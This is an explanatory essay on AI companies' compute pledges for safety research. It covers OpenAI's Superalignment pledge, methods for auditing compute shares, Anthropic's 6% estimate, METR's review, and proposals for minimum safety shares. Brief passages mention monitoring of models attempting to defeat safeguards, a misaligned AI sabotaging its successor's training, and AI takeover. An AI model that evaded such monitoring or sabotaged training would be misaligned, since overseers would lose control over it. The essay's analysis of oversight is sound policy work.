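OpenAI has a fair point about the recipient. It wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so Superalignment receiving less than 20% does not by itself break the promise. But the same post called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", and it is hard to see why a company would refuse compute to its chief bet while generously funding the same research elsewhere.

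The change of purpose, from aligning superintelligence to AI safety in general, is harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI described Superalignment as an addition to its existing safety work, which covered the safety of ChatGPT and problems such as misuse, bias and disinformation. "AI safety" normally includes all of this work. Suppose OpenAI pledged 20 units of compute and, over four years, used 2 on the Superalignment team, 3 on other teams working on superintelligence and 15 on making ChatGPT safer. It would have used all 20 on AI safety but only 5 on what it promised. Indonesia similarly counted school meals as education spending, but it had to make the change in a budget law, which teachers could challenge in court.

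OpenAI could reply that work on present systems overlaps with work on future ones. Its 2023 post proposed studying superintelligence alignment through experiments on existing models, and a method that stops today's model from deceiving its users may help with a more powerful one. Some work on current products should therefore count towards the pledge, though probably not a filter that keeps ChatGPT from repeating a false election rumour.

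Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already signalled a change of direction after Leike resigned. By Kahn's account, they planned to focus much more on testing models under development than on theories about how to control future ones. This may be the better way to make AI safe, but it changes what the compute is for. A company that changes its mind about a promise can say so openly instead of claiming that the new version is what it always meant.

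OpenAI also did not correct the senators' misreading. It referred to the resources it "had secured" without saying that this was a fixed amount from a year earlier, already a shrinking share of its total compute. Nor did it say how much compute it had used for safety work. That figure would have been the simplest answer to Kahn's sources, because if OpenAI had given the compute to other safety teams, it could have said how much.

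### The Musk trial

A lawsuit might have forced OpenAI to disclose the numbers. Elon Musk, another of its co-founders, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that OpenAI had come to focus less on research and more on products. OpenAI also dissolved her team, which was separate from Superalignment and studied the risks of highly capable AI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that under cross-examination she acknowledged that developing commercial AI took a great deal of compute but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The newspaper dates the end of both teams to late 2024, which must be wrong for Superalignment because Kahn reported its closure in May 2024.

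Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. His opinion is strong evidence of the team's importance, but neither he nor Campbell is reported to have given a figure for its compute. Tech Brew reported that Musk's lawyer tried to bring up the New Yorker article while questioning Altman, but the judge quickly stopped him.

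The jury in Musk's lawsuit found for OpenAI on 18 May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The suit was not about the compute pledge, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company kept it.

### A different 20%

In August 2026, OpenAI published a 20% figure for safety that is unrelated to its 2023 pledge. The company had expanded its monitoring of powerful models, using automated systems to look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference is the computing a model does when it runs, for example to answer a question. If OpenAI monitors 50 units of inference, it uses about 10 more for the monitoring, regardless of how much compute the rest of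 the company uses.

The new figure still shows how easily OpenAI could meet the pledge as it described it to the senators. In the illustration, monitoring 100 units of inference, only about 6% of what the company uses in the fourth year, would take 20 units, which is the whole pledge. OpenAI might even argue that the monitoring fits the 2023 wording, since it had expected other teams to help with scaling the new alignment methods "up to deployment".

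OpenAI's expanded monitoring would be a weak argument for the pledge's success. The company expanded it after a security incident and early evidence that its next model might be capable of serious cyberattacks, so it would have needed the compute even without the 2023 pledge. OpenAI also wrote that it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research", but it gave no percentage for that research and did not mention the pledge.

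Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise, because it hasn't published how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023 or how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment across all its teams. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to meet the literal promise, and doing so could take a very small part of the compute it has now. The Superalignment team, which existed for only ten months, can no longer benefit. According to Leike and to Kahn's sources, it was short of compute during that time.

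## How can an AI company's compute share be measured and audited?

Nobody outside OpenAI can check its 2023 pledge without a record of what its chips did. Two publications from autumn 2026 describe how a company could produce such a record. In September, Anthropic published an estimate of its own safety share, the part of its compute that goes to safety work. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed a full system of logs, categories, public reports and outside audits.

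### What the chips do

An AI company trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Before a large training run, researchers test ideas in many smaller experiments. The company then runs the finished model to answer customers' requests. Its own staff also use the model, for example to write code or to produce practice material for the next model. The company runs separate, smaller models to check the traffic for signs of misuse. At any moment some chips are idle because they are broken, kept as spares or too new to be in use.

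Safety research needs several of these activities. To find out whether a model deceives its users, a researcher may have to train a version of it, run experiments on it and collect thousands of its answers. To work out a company's safety share, someone therefore has to decide what each computing job was for, because a list of machines doesn't show that. American agencies similarly have to decide which contracts count as research.

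### One unit for different chips

The simplest measure of a computing job is chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. But Anthropic rents chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and these chips do very different amounts of work in an hour.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts different AI chips to the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The research group Epoch AI divides the number of simple calculations a chip can perform each second, according to its specifications, by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53.

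The conversion can greatly change a safety share. In this example, a company runs all its safety work on Trainium2 chips and everything else on GB200s.

| Work | Chip-hours | H100s per chip | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10,000 | 0.66 | 6,600 |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 2.53 | 227,700 |
| *Safety share* | *10%* | | *2.8%* |

A company that gives its safety team older, slower chips could truthfully report that safety work gets 10% of its chip-hours, even if it gets less than 3% of the calculations. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had the company's oldest hardware, so counting chips would also have overstated that team's share of compute.

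Specifications are only a rough guide to real speed, which also depends on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory and how well the software suits it. A company that picked its own conversion ratios could favour the chips its safety teams use, which is one reason Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios. Counting money instead of calculations would avoid the ratios, but prices vary with contract length and size. Epoch AI can narrow Anthropic's 2024 price for an H100-hour only to about $1.50 to $2.50.

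A company also has to decide which chips to count as its own. Customers can use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on chips those companies run. Anthropic pays for this compute, and Epoch AI estimates that it made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, so Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total. If a company uses 4 out of 100 units of compute for safety, and 10 of the 100 are on a partner's cloud service, its safety share is 4% with those 10 units and 4.4% without them. A fair argument for leaving them out is that the company may be unable to move those chips to research.

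### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is performed by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic published it days after Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down together. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company explained its methods so that rivals could make the same measurements. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

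The estimate that safety work took about 6% applies only to compute for research and development, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Safety work's share of all Anthropic's compute that week would be about 4.2% if research and development took 70% of the total, or about 2.4% if it took 40%.

Anthropic also estimated that research driven by AI took about 12% of the same base, EconoTimes reports. Adding the two figures could count some compute twice, because AI agents can do safety research too. The 12% also doesn't show how much of the research AI performs. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, by a separate measure taken in August. The 12% and the 26% cover different months and count different things, so both can be right.

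One week is about 2% of a year, and research compute use varies from week to week. Suppose safety teams normally use 6 units a week and other researchers use 94. If the company starts a large training run that uses another 50 units a week, the safety share falls from 6% to 4%, though the safety teams still use 6 units. If the safety teams instead run an experiment that doubles their use for a week, their share rises to 11.3%.

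The week in July ended almost two months before Anthropic published the figure, so the company could have looked at several weeks and chosen one. Nothing suggests that it did, and 6% is not an impressive figure. But regular reports for periods fixed in advance would remove the doubt. Anthropic describes its figures as a snapshot and expects them to change if companies agree to slow down.

The estimate is still useful. Even if it was wrong by half, safety work took well under a fifth of Anthropic's research compute that week. Later reports can also be compared with it, provided Anthropic keeps the same definitions.

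### From chip logs to a published share

Dean and Larsen designed their system to let outsiders verify a slowdown, in which companies would move compute away from research that makes AI models more capable. The system's records could also show how much compute goes to safety.

The company starts by logging every job, with its chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it also logs the code and data, any further jobs that this one started, and any AI agent that launched it. Auditors need these links to trace jobs back to a purpose, because an agent can start many jobs on its own. For a customer's request, the company logs the model, the amount of text and whether it later uses the exchange for training. It also keeps the text, unless the customer's contract forbids that.

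Next, the company converts the chip-hours to one unit. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. A job counts as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. That includes experimenting with better algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and using models internally to support any of these. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle.

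Dean and Larsen accept that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline. They argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capabilities gains with compute from the other category. This is reasonable for a slowdown, which aims to limit those gains. The exact line matters much more for a safety pledge, because the amounts are smaller.

The company then publishes the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies its auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. A project that used twice as much compute as another is twice as likely to be in the sample.

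Thirty projects are enough to catch large-scale mislabelling. If 10% of the compute in the sampled category went to capabilities work, the chance that all 30 projects are genuine is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 2% was mislabelled, the chance is about 55%, so the sample would miss it more often than not. Both figures assume that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description. Since the company writes the descriptions, an auditor should compare them with the logged code.

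Finally, an independent auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen also want a false report to have legal consequences. They would begin with SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and later move the figures into financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on chips. Financial disclosures carry more risk because investors can sue over false statements that matter to the share price. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has already filed an S-1, the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public.

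The threat of liability could make the figures more accurate even before an audit. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if they could be held liable for them. They acknowledge that this won't stop executives who are determined to lie, or staff who hide information from their managers.

### One set of accounts, several safety shares

Dean and Larsen's report gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research. Serving customers takes 19%, and another 2% goes to customer requests that the company later uses in training. Safeguard classifiers, which are models that check for misuse, take 4%, and the remaining 7% is idle.

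The company could calculate its safety share from these figures in several ways.

| What counts as safety | Base | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Other research | All compute in use | 4 ÷ 93 | 4.3% |
| Other research | All research | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | All research and classifiers | 8 ÷ 72 | 11.1% |

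If the company had pledged 5% for safety without defining its terms, it would miss that target under the calculations in the top two rows and meet it under the rest. The 5.9% is close to Anthropic's 6%, but the company is invented, and Anthropic may define safety work differently.

The most important choice is whether to count the classifiers, since counting them doubles the share of all compute. They protect the public, but the compute they need depends on customer traffic. If traffic doubled, the classifiers might need 8 units instead of 4, and the company would report more safety work without doing any more research. OpenAI's monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the activity it covers, would grow in the same way. A company should report separate figures for classifiers and safety research, and a pledge should name the one it covers.

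Even the 4% for other research only roughly matches safety research. It includes any research that does little for capabilities, so a study of how people use chatbots might qualify, and it excludes safety research that makes models more capable.

### Joint work, missing chips and reused traffic

Much spending on AI safety research is what accountants call a joint cost, a cost that serves two products at once. For example, training language models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also helped turn the models into popular products.

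Suppose a safety team spends 3 units of compute on tests that only look for dangerous behaviour and 3 on a training method that makes the model both more honest and more useful. The company could report 6 units because the safety team did all the work, 3 under Dean and Larsen's rule, or 4.5 if it counted half of the training. NATO handles a similar problem by counting only the military part of a project, but a training run may have no separate part that makes the model safer. Reporting work that serves both purposes separately would be better, because readers could then decide how much of it to count.

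Misclassification is hard to detect because the work never leaves the company. When a company reassigns a chip-hour from one research team's account to another's, the change leaves no trace outside, much as when Chinese firms recorded office costs as research.

A company's report may also omit compute that others supply, such as when it pays a contractor to prepare training data on the contractor's chips or does research with a partner that has its own. Plenty of compute is available for this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If the company in the example moved 20 of its 64 units of capabilities research elsewhere and left them out of its report, its 4 units for other research would be 5% of the remaining 80 units instead of 4% of 100.

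An auditor can look for missing chips by comparing the log with someone else's records, such as cloud bills or electricity use. Outsiders already make rough comparisons of this kind. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An estimate based on its cloud spending was 1.64 million. The estimates are close, but the range is so wide that OpenAI could leave a fifth of its chips out of a report without contradicting either one. An auditor with the actual bills could calculate the total much more precisely, but the bills wouldn't show what the chips were used for.

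Customer traffic causes a different problem because the same computation can serve two purposes. A company can run a model to answer a paying customer, then train its next model on the exchange. Dean and Larsen therefore separate the 2% of compute whose output feeds training from the 19% that only serves customers. Their figure of 66% for capabilities research without a slowdown matches the 64% plus this 2%.

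Adding the 2% to research lowers the safety share only slightly, from 5.9% to 5.7% of research compute. It matters more in a slowdown such as Dean and Larsen's, in which capabilities research falls to 20% of compute and serving customers rises to 51%. If the same proportion of customer traffic as before fed training, that traffic would use about 5% of all compute, equal to a quarter of the capabilities allowance.

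### How much error is acceptable

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. That figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not an error rate from a trial audit.

The estimate assumes that companies would accept the extra auditing, and that auditors would find nearly all the compute companies use elsewhere and spot most of the capabilities work in the wrong category. Using compute elsewhere and miscategorizing work are among the weaknesses that worry Dean and Larsen most, partly because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. Dean and Larsen want each company to state explicitly in every report that it is doing neither.

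An audit error of 6% of all compute would be tolerable in a slowdown that cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20%. An audit with that error could not verify the 4% for other research in the example, because the true figure could be anything from zero to 10%. If the error is instead 6% of the capabilities figure, it comes to about 4% of all compute, which is as large as the amount for other research. The audit could confirm the 4% only if the error was 6% of the 4% itself, giving a range of 3.8% to 4.2%.

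An audit that can verify a slowdown may therefore be too imprecise to verify a safety pledge. Auditors could partly solve this by examining the safety work directly. A company that uses 4% of its compute for safety has far fewer safety jobs than capabilities jobs, so an auditor could review every large safety job instead of a sample. Errors in measuring the company's total compute matter less, since overlooking 6% of it would make a true share of 4% appear as 4.3%.

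### What METR could see

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already tested how much an outsider can learn inside an AI company. From August to October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR used some of the records that a compute auditor would need, although it was not studying how much compute goes to safety.

METR's team was equal to about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and test results. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the project. It therefore avoided the conflict of interest that 1% for the Planet has when it collects dues from the companies it certifies, but it still needed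 Anthropic's permission to do the work.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its rivals develop AI faster.

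The agreement did let METR publish its broadest conclusions freely, tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether a finding depended on them. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Still, this arrangement is weaker than an ordinary financial audit, in which the auditor's working papers are private but the accounts are public. METR's readers did not get to see most of the material it was assessing.

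METR's access let it find things that no outsider could have seen. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2. A company could similarly report that its safety share had reached its target without revealing that it only just did.

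METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also criticised the survey for having too few participants and overly coarse questions. It judged the published evidence inadequate, although other evidence led it to agree with Anthropic's conclusion. A company could easily make the same kind of mistake with missing data in a compute report by counting every unlabelled job as safety work.

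However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This would be a serious restriction for an auditor of compute. An auditor who receives a spreadsheet of jobs can check the arithmetic and ask about individual entries, but needs access to the systems to find out whether the spreadsheet is complete.

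The redactions also leave outsiders to argue about questions that better compute figures might settle. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's part below half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress depends on both research labour and research compute:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

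If AI doubles research labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46, or by a factor of 2 if the company also doubles its research compute. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add compute as AI made its researchers more productive, so some of the gain that METR attributes to AI may come from the extra compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but research compute also includes compute used for experiments.

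A published compute split would help with this dispute only if Anthropic also gave the total. If the company's total compute tripled while research stayed at 70%, research would have three times as many chips, but the percentages would not show the increase.

Anthropic has promised more regular access. It plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, who would see roughly what its internal risk teams see and monitor figures that include how compute is divided. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with such evaluators, and proposes that legislation cover both auditing and embedded evaluators. For now, Anthropic sets the terms itself. Its safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contain the procedures for choosing outside reviewers, giving them access and redacting its risk reports.

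Anthropic would have less reason to redact the share of research compute used for safety than most of what METR saw. A rival could learn a lot from the details of a training method, but very little from knowing that safety work took 6% of research compute one week and 5% the next. An auditor could confirm those percentages, and the definitions behind them, without publishing the jobs the company used to calculate them.

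## How large should the safety share be, and is a share the right target?

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute, but that figure doesn't show whether 6% is enough. The best-known proposals would set the share at a quarter or a third, though these are fractions of different things.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, arguing that the world was putting far more into making AI powerful than into making it safe. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) cites this call as a forerunner of current proposals.

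*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, proposes that companies devote 25% of compute to safety before their models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. The index combines many tests of AI models into one score.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting and policy group AI Futures Project, proposes two minimums once AI can fully automate coding. A company would spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The 70% minimum would let companies keep earning money during a slowdown. Dean and Larsen, writing for the same group, would instead cap capabilities research at 15% or 20% of compute.

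The table applies the proposals to Dean and Larsen's invented company, which has 100 units of compute. It uses 68 of them for research, including only 4 for work other than capabilities. The table treats Bengio and colleagues' budget as compute alone, though that budget would also include salaries.

| Proposal | Base | Minimum for safety | Limit on capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Research | 22.7 units | 45.3 units |
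| ptd | All compute | 25 units | None |
| AI Futures Project | All compute | 25 units | 5 units |
| Dean and Larsen, 20% cap | All compute | None | 20 units |

A third of research compute and a quarter of all compute are nearly equal here only because this company uses so much of its compute for research. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, research compute would shrink to 30 units, and a third of that would be 10.

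Companies have not accepted any of these figures. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but Gan points out that it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

### The nuclear comparison

ptd takes the 25% from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of the cost of building a plant. The trigger of 205 points comes from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, at $700 billion, and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169.

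ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. From 169 to 205 is 7.2 doublings, which would multiply the damage by about 147, to between $440 billion and $880 billion. That range includes Chernobyl, which is presumably why ptd chose 205. But if danger doubled every 10 points instead, the damage at 205 would be only $36 billion to $73 billion. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate.

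Nuclear regulators set requirements for what a plant must withstand, and meeting them costs roughly 25% of the budget. The regulators don't require builders to spend that share. A cheaper design that met the same requirements for 15% would be just as safe.

Nuclear and AI safety budgets also buy different things. A nuclear builder pays for containment walls and backup cooling, which engineers already know how to design. The closest equivalent at an AI company is the monitoring and safeguards around a running model. Safety research is closer to working out how to build a containment wall, and the price of a finished wall is a poor guide to what that research should cost. The comparison does show that an industry can spend a quarter of its construction costs on safety and still operate, although high costs are one reason Western countries build so few reactors.

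### Gan's model

Gan asks which uses of compute a company should cut to do more safety research, and when. In the model, a company divides its compute among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. The company starts with AI that can automate coding and finishes with AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 45% of compute for customers, 50% for capabilities and 5% for safety. The chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time is 75%.

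The danger in any month is:

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from keeping a model of a given ability in use for a month, and k is the risk from each step up in ability. Slowing down adds more months of risk h but doesn't change the total risk from k. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces all later danger. An increase of 0.69 in S halves that danger.

Safety research adds to S with diminishing returns:

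speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

At full speed, half of the company's learning comes from studying the models it has released, which needs no dedicated compute. Raising the safety share from 5% to about 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

Customers may lose services worth up to 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The table compares ways to use that allowance if all the extra safety compute comes from customers.

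| Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8%, then 5% after 30% of the progress in ability | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

Safety research is more worthwhile early because knowledge gained at the start reduces all the danger that follows. Early research also takes less away from customers, since the company has less compute then and weaker models to serve them with. The rule could be simple, because a single switch from a share of about 26% to 5% achieves most of the gain.

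Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the best customer-funded rule lowers it to 14%. The rule removes about 49% of the total hazard, H, both here and when it lowers the chance from 75% to 51%. H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The timing conflicts with ptd's proposal, under which the share would start at 25% and then rise. ptd's trigger of 205 points is also just below 210, the level at which AI outperforms top experts in the AI Futures Project's model. By then Gan's period of danger is nearly over, and there is little left for new knowledge to protect.

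The conflict depends largely on whether safety research gets easier as AI improves. The AI Futures Project expects time to be most valuable late in the process, when smarter AI can help with alignment. For the main results, Gan assumes that safety research stays equally productive. Gan calculates that the company should shift compute from customers to safety over time only if that productivity more than triples during the period. Such an increase doesn't seem far-fetched in a model where AI makes capabilities research ten times faster.

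### Why 51% is not a forecast

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which gave the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. In the same example, the project supposed that strict regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan interpreted this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore isn't evidence that safety research works well, because Gan assumed that it does.

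The main version also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because an AI still under control can help align its successors. Gan also tested a version in which the danger continues afterwards. In that version, a constant share chosen under the same limit on lost services leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

Gan presents the results as implications of the example's assumptions, and they are useful as such. The benefit of acting early holds whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%, but it depends on safety knowledge staying useful as models improve, which nobody has established.

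### Should customers or researchers give up compute?

If the compute for safety comes from customers, new models arrive on schedule, but customers get less service. If it comes from capabilities research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability. But people also live longer with the risks of each level, and customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's model, halving capabilities research from the start delays the end of the period by only about four months, because compute keeps growing.

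Taking a unit of compute from capabilities research removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers, but it can also leave customers worse off because it delays the end of the period. After the period ends, the company no longer needs compute for capabilities research. If it can immediately use those chips to serve customers, each month of delay deprives customers of substantial compute, and they lose less when the compute is taken from them directly. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, delay does customers little harm, and capabilities research should give up compute too.

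The answer also changes when capabilities research takes more than about 64% of compute, because each additional percentage point then has less effect on the pace of progress. Anthropic's financial filings imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that basis, Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capabilities research before it rations customers further. But the 73% includes free users and staff use of the models, so the research share could be below 64%.

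With the 11.5% limit, also letting the company cut capabilities research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point under the most flexible rules. If customers could lose six times as much, research cuts would lower that chance from 30% to 21%, even when the freed chips can serve customers immediately.

### Does more compute buy more safety?

A company can devote a quarter of its compute to safety and waste most of it. The forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that much of the available benefit may come from using very safe but resource-intensive AI agents for the less than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If such tasks take 1% of a company's compute and careful treatment makes them use ten times as much, total use rises by only 9%. That company could be safer than one that spends 25% of its compute on the same precautions for every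 task. But developing such agents takes research, and OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had to shelve ambitious projects for lack of chips. A minimum share prevents that kind of neglect, though it can't ensure that the research is good.

Good researchers and ideas may be scarcer than chips. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a constant share gives its safety team four times as much compute each year, and the team is unlikely to grow that fast. Gan's model has no limit on staff, but it does include diminishing returns, and the result depends heavily on how quickly they set in. With a power of 0.2 instead of the square root in the learning formula, tripling the safety share speeds up learning by 12% instead of 36%.

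AI agents may ease the shortage, because companies can increasingly use compute for research that once needed people. The AI Futures Project also proposes letting companies donate compute to outside safety groups. Congress dealt with the same worry in the genome project by waiving the minimum for ethics funding when too few proposals were good enough. An AI company would need a similar waiver, but an outsider should decide when it applies.

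Safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project allows 5% of compute for capabilities and 25% for safety, and assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. Gan found that a regulator's choice suffered most from not knowing about this effect in advance. When safety research had no such side effects, a constant share chosen without knowing how productive the research was came within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice from the same list of options. With side effects, the gap reached 5.9 points.

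The AI Futures Project's remedy is to make companies publish the code and results of the work they count as safety research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be funding improvements that its rivals could also use. Auditors would mainly have to check that the work had been published, which is easier than judging its purpose. But a company might keep its best models and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The project would allow some redactions for this reason.

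Publication also discourages companies from relabelling capabilities research as safety work, which is a serious risk when the minimum is high. The company in the first table does at most 4 units of safety research and would suddenly have to do 25. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, if it labelled 5 units of capabilities research as part of that 25, it would double its capabilities research from 5 units to 10. The project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if a company used all of it for capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked.

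A strict definition would help too. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss actual capabilities research. This makes sense for a cap on capabilities research. A safety minimum that used the same definition would stop companies from counting doubtful work as safety research, but it would also exclude research that serves both safety and capabilities.

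### Should monitoring count?

*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI won't bill customers for it. If a company with 100 units of compute used 70 for customer traffic, similar monitoring would take another 14. If those 14 units counted towards a 25% safety minimum, only 11 of the required 25 would be left for research.

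There is a good case for counting monitoring toward the safety share. Monitoring can stop a dangerous action today, while research may take years to help anyone. The nuclear figure behind ptd's 25% also consists largely of this kind of protection. If a pledge excluded monitoring, a company might skimp on it to meet its research target.

A spending target is a poor way to get good monitoring. Suppose engineers find a way to catch the same attacks with half the compute. The company is just as safe, but its safety share falls by 7 points, and it would have to spend those points on something else to meet its target. Similarly, the 80% rule gave American insurers little reason to bargain for cheaper care.

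A better rule would require monitoring directly, by specifying which activities a company must watch and how many planted attacks its monitoring system must catch. A minimum share could then cover only research, whose results nobody can specify in advance.

### A fixed sum, a cap or a required result

A company could promise a fixed amount of compute instead of a share. A fixed amount suits a planned set of experiments, but it becomes a small part of the company's total compute as the company grows, as with OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

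Whether the target should be a share or a fixed amount depends on what safety researchers need. An experiment on 1,000 chips gives the same result however many other chips the company owns, which favours a fixed amount. But researchers also need to study the newest models, which take more compute each year. Gan's main results don't show which target is better, because they rest on the assumption that learning depends on the share and not on the amount.

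A cap on capabilities research addresses the source of the danger more directly than a minimum for safety research does. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

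However, a cap doesn't guarantee more safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, 45 units move out of capabilities research. About 31 go to customers, 7 to the models that check for misuse, and 7 to other research. For this reason, the AI Futures Project combines its cap with a safety minimum.

The AI Futures Project also considers letting companies do research only with the help of models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which a misaligned AI could sabotage its successor's training. In the more recent *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group's Lifland (2026) favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

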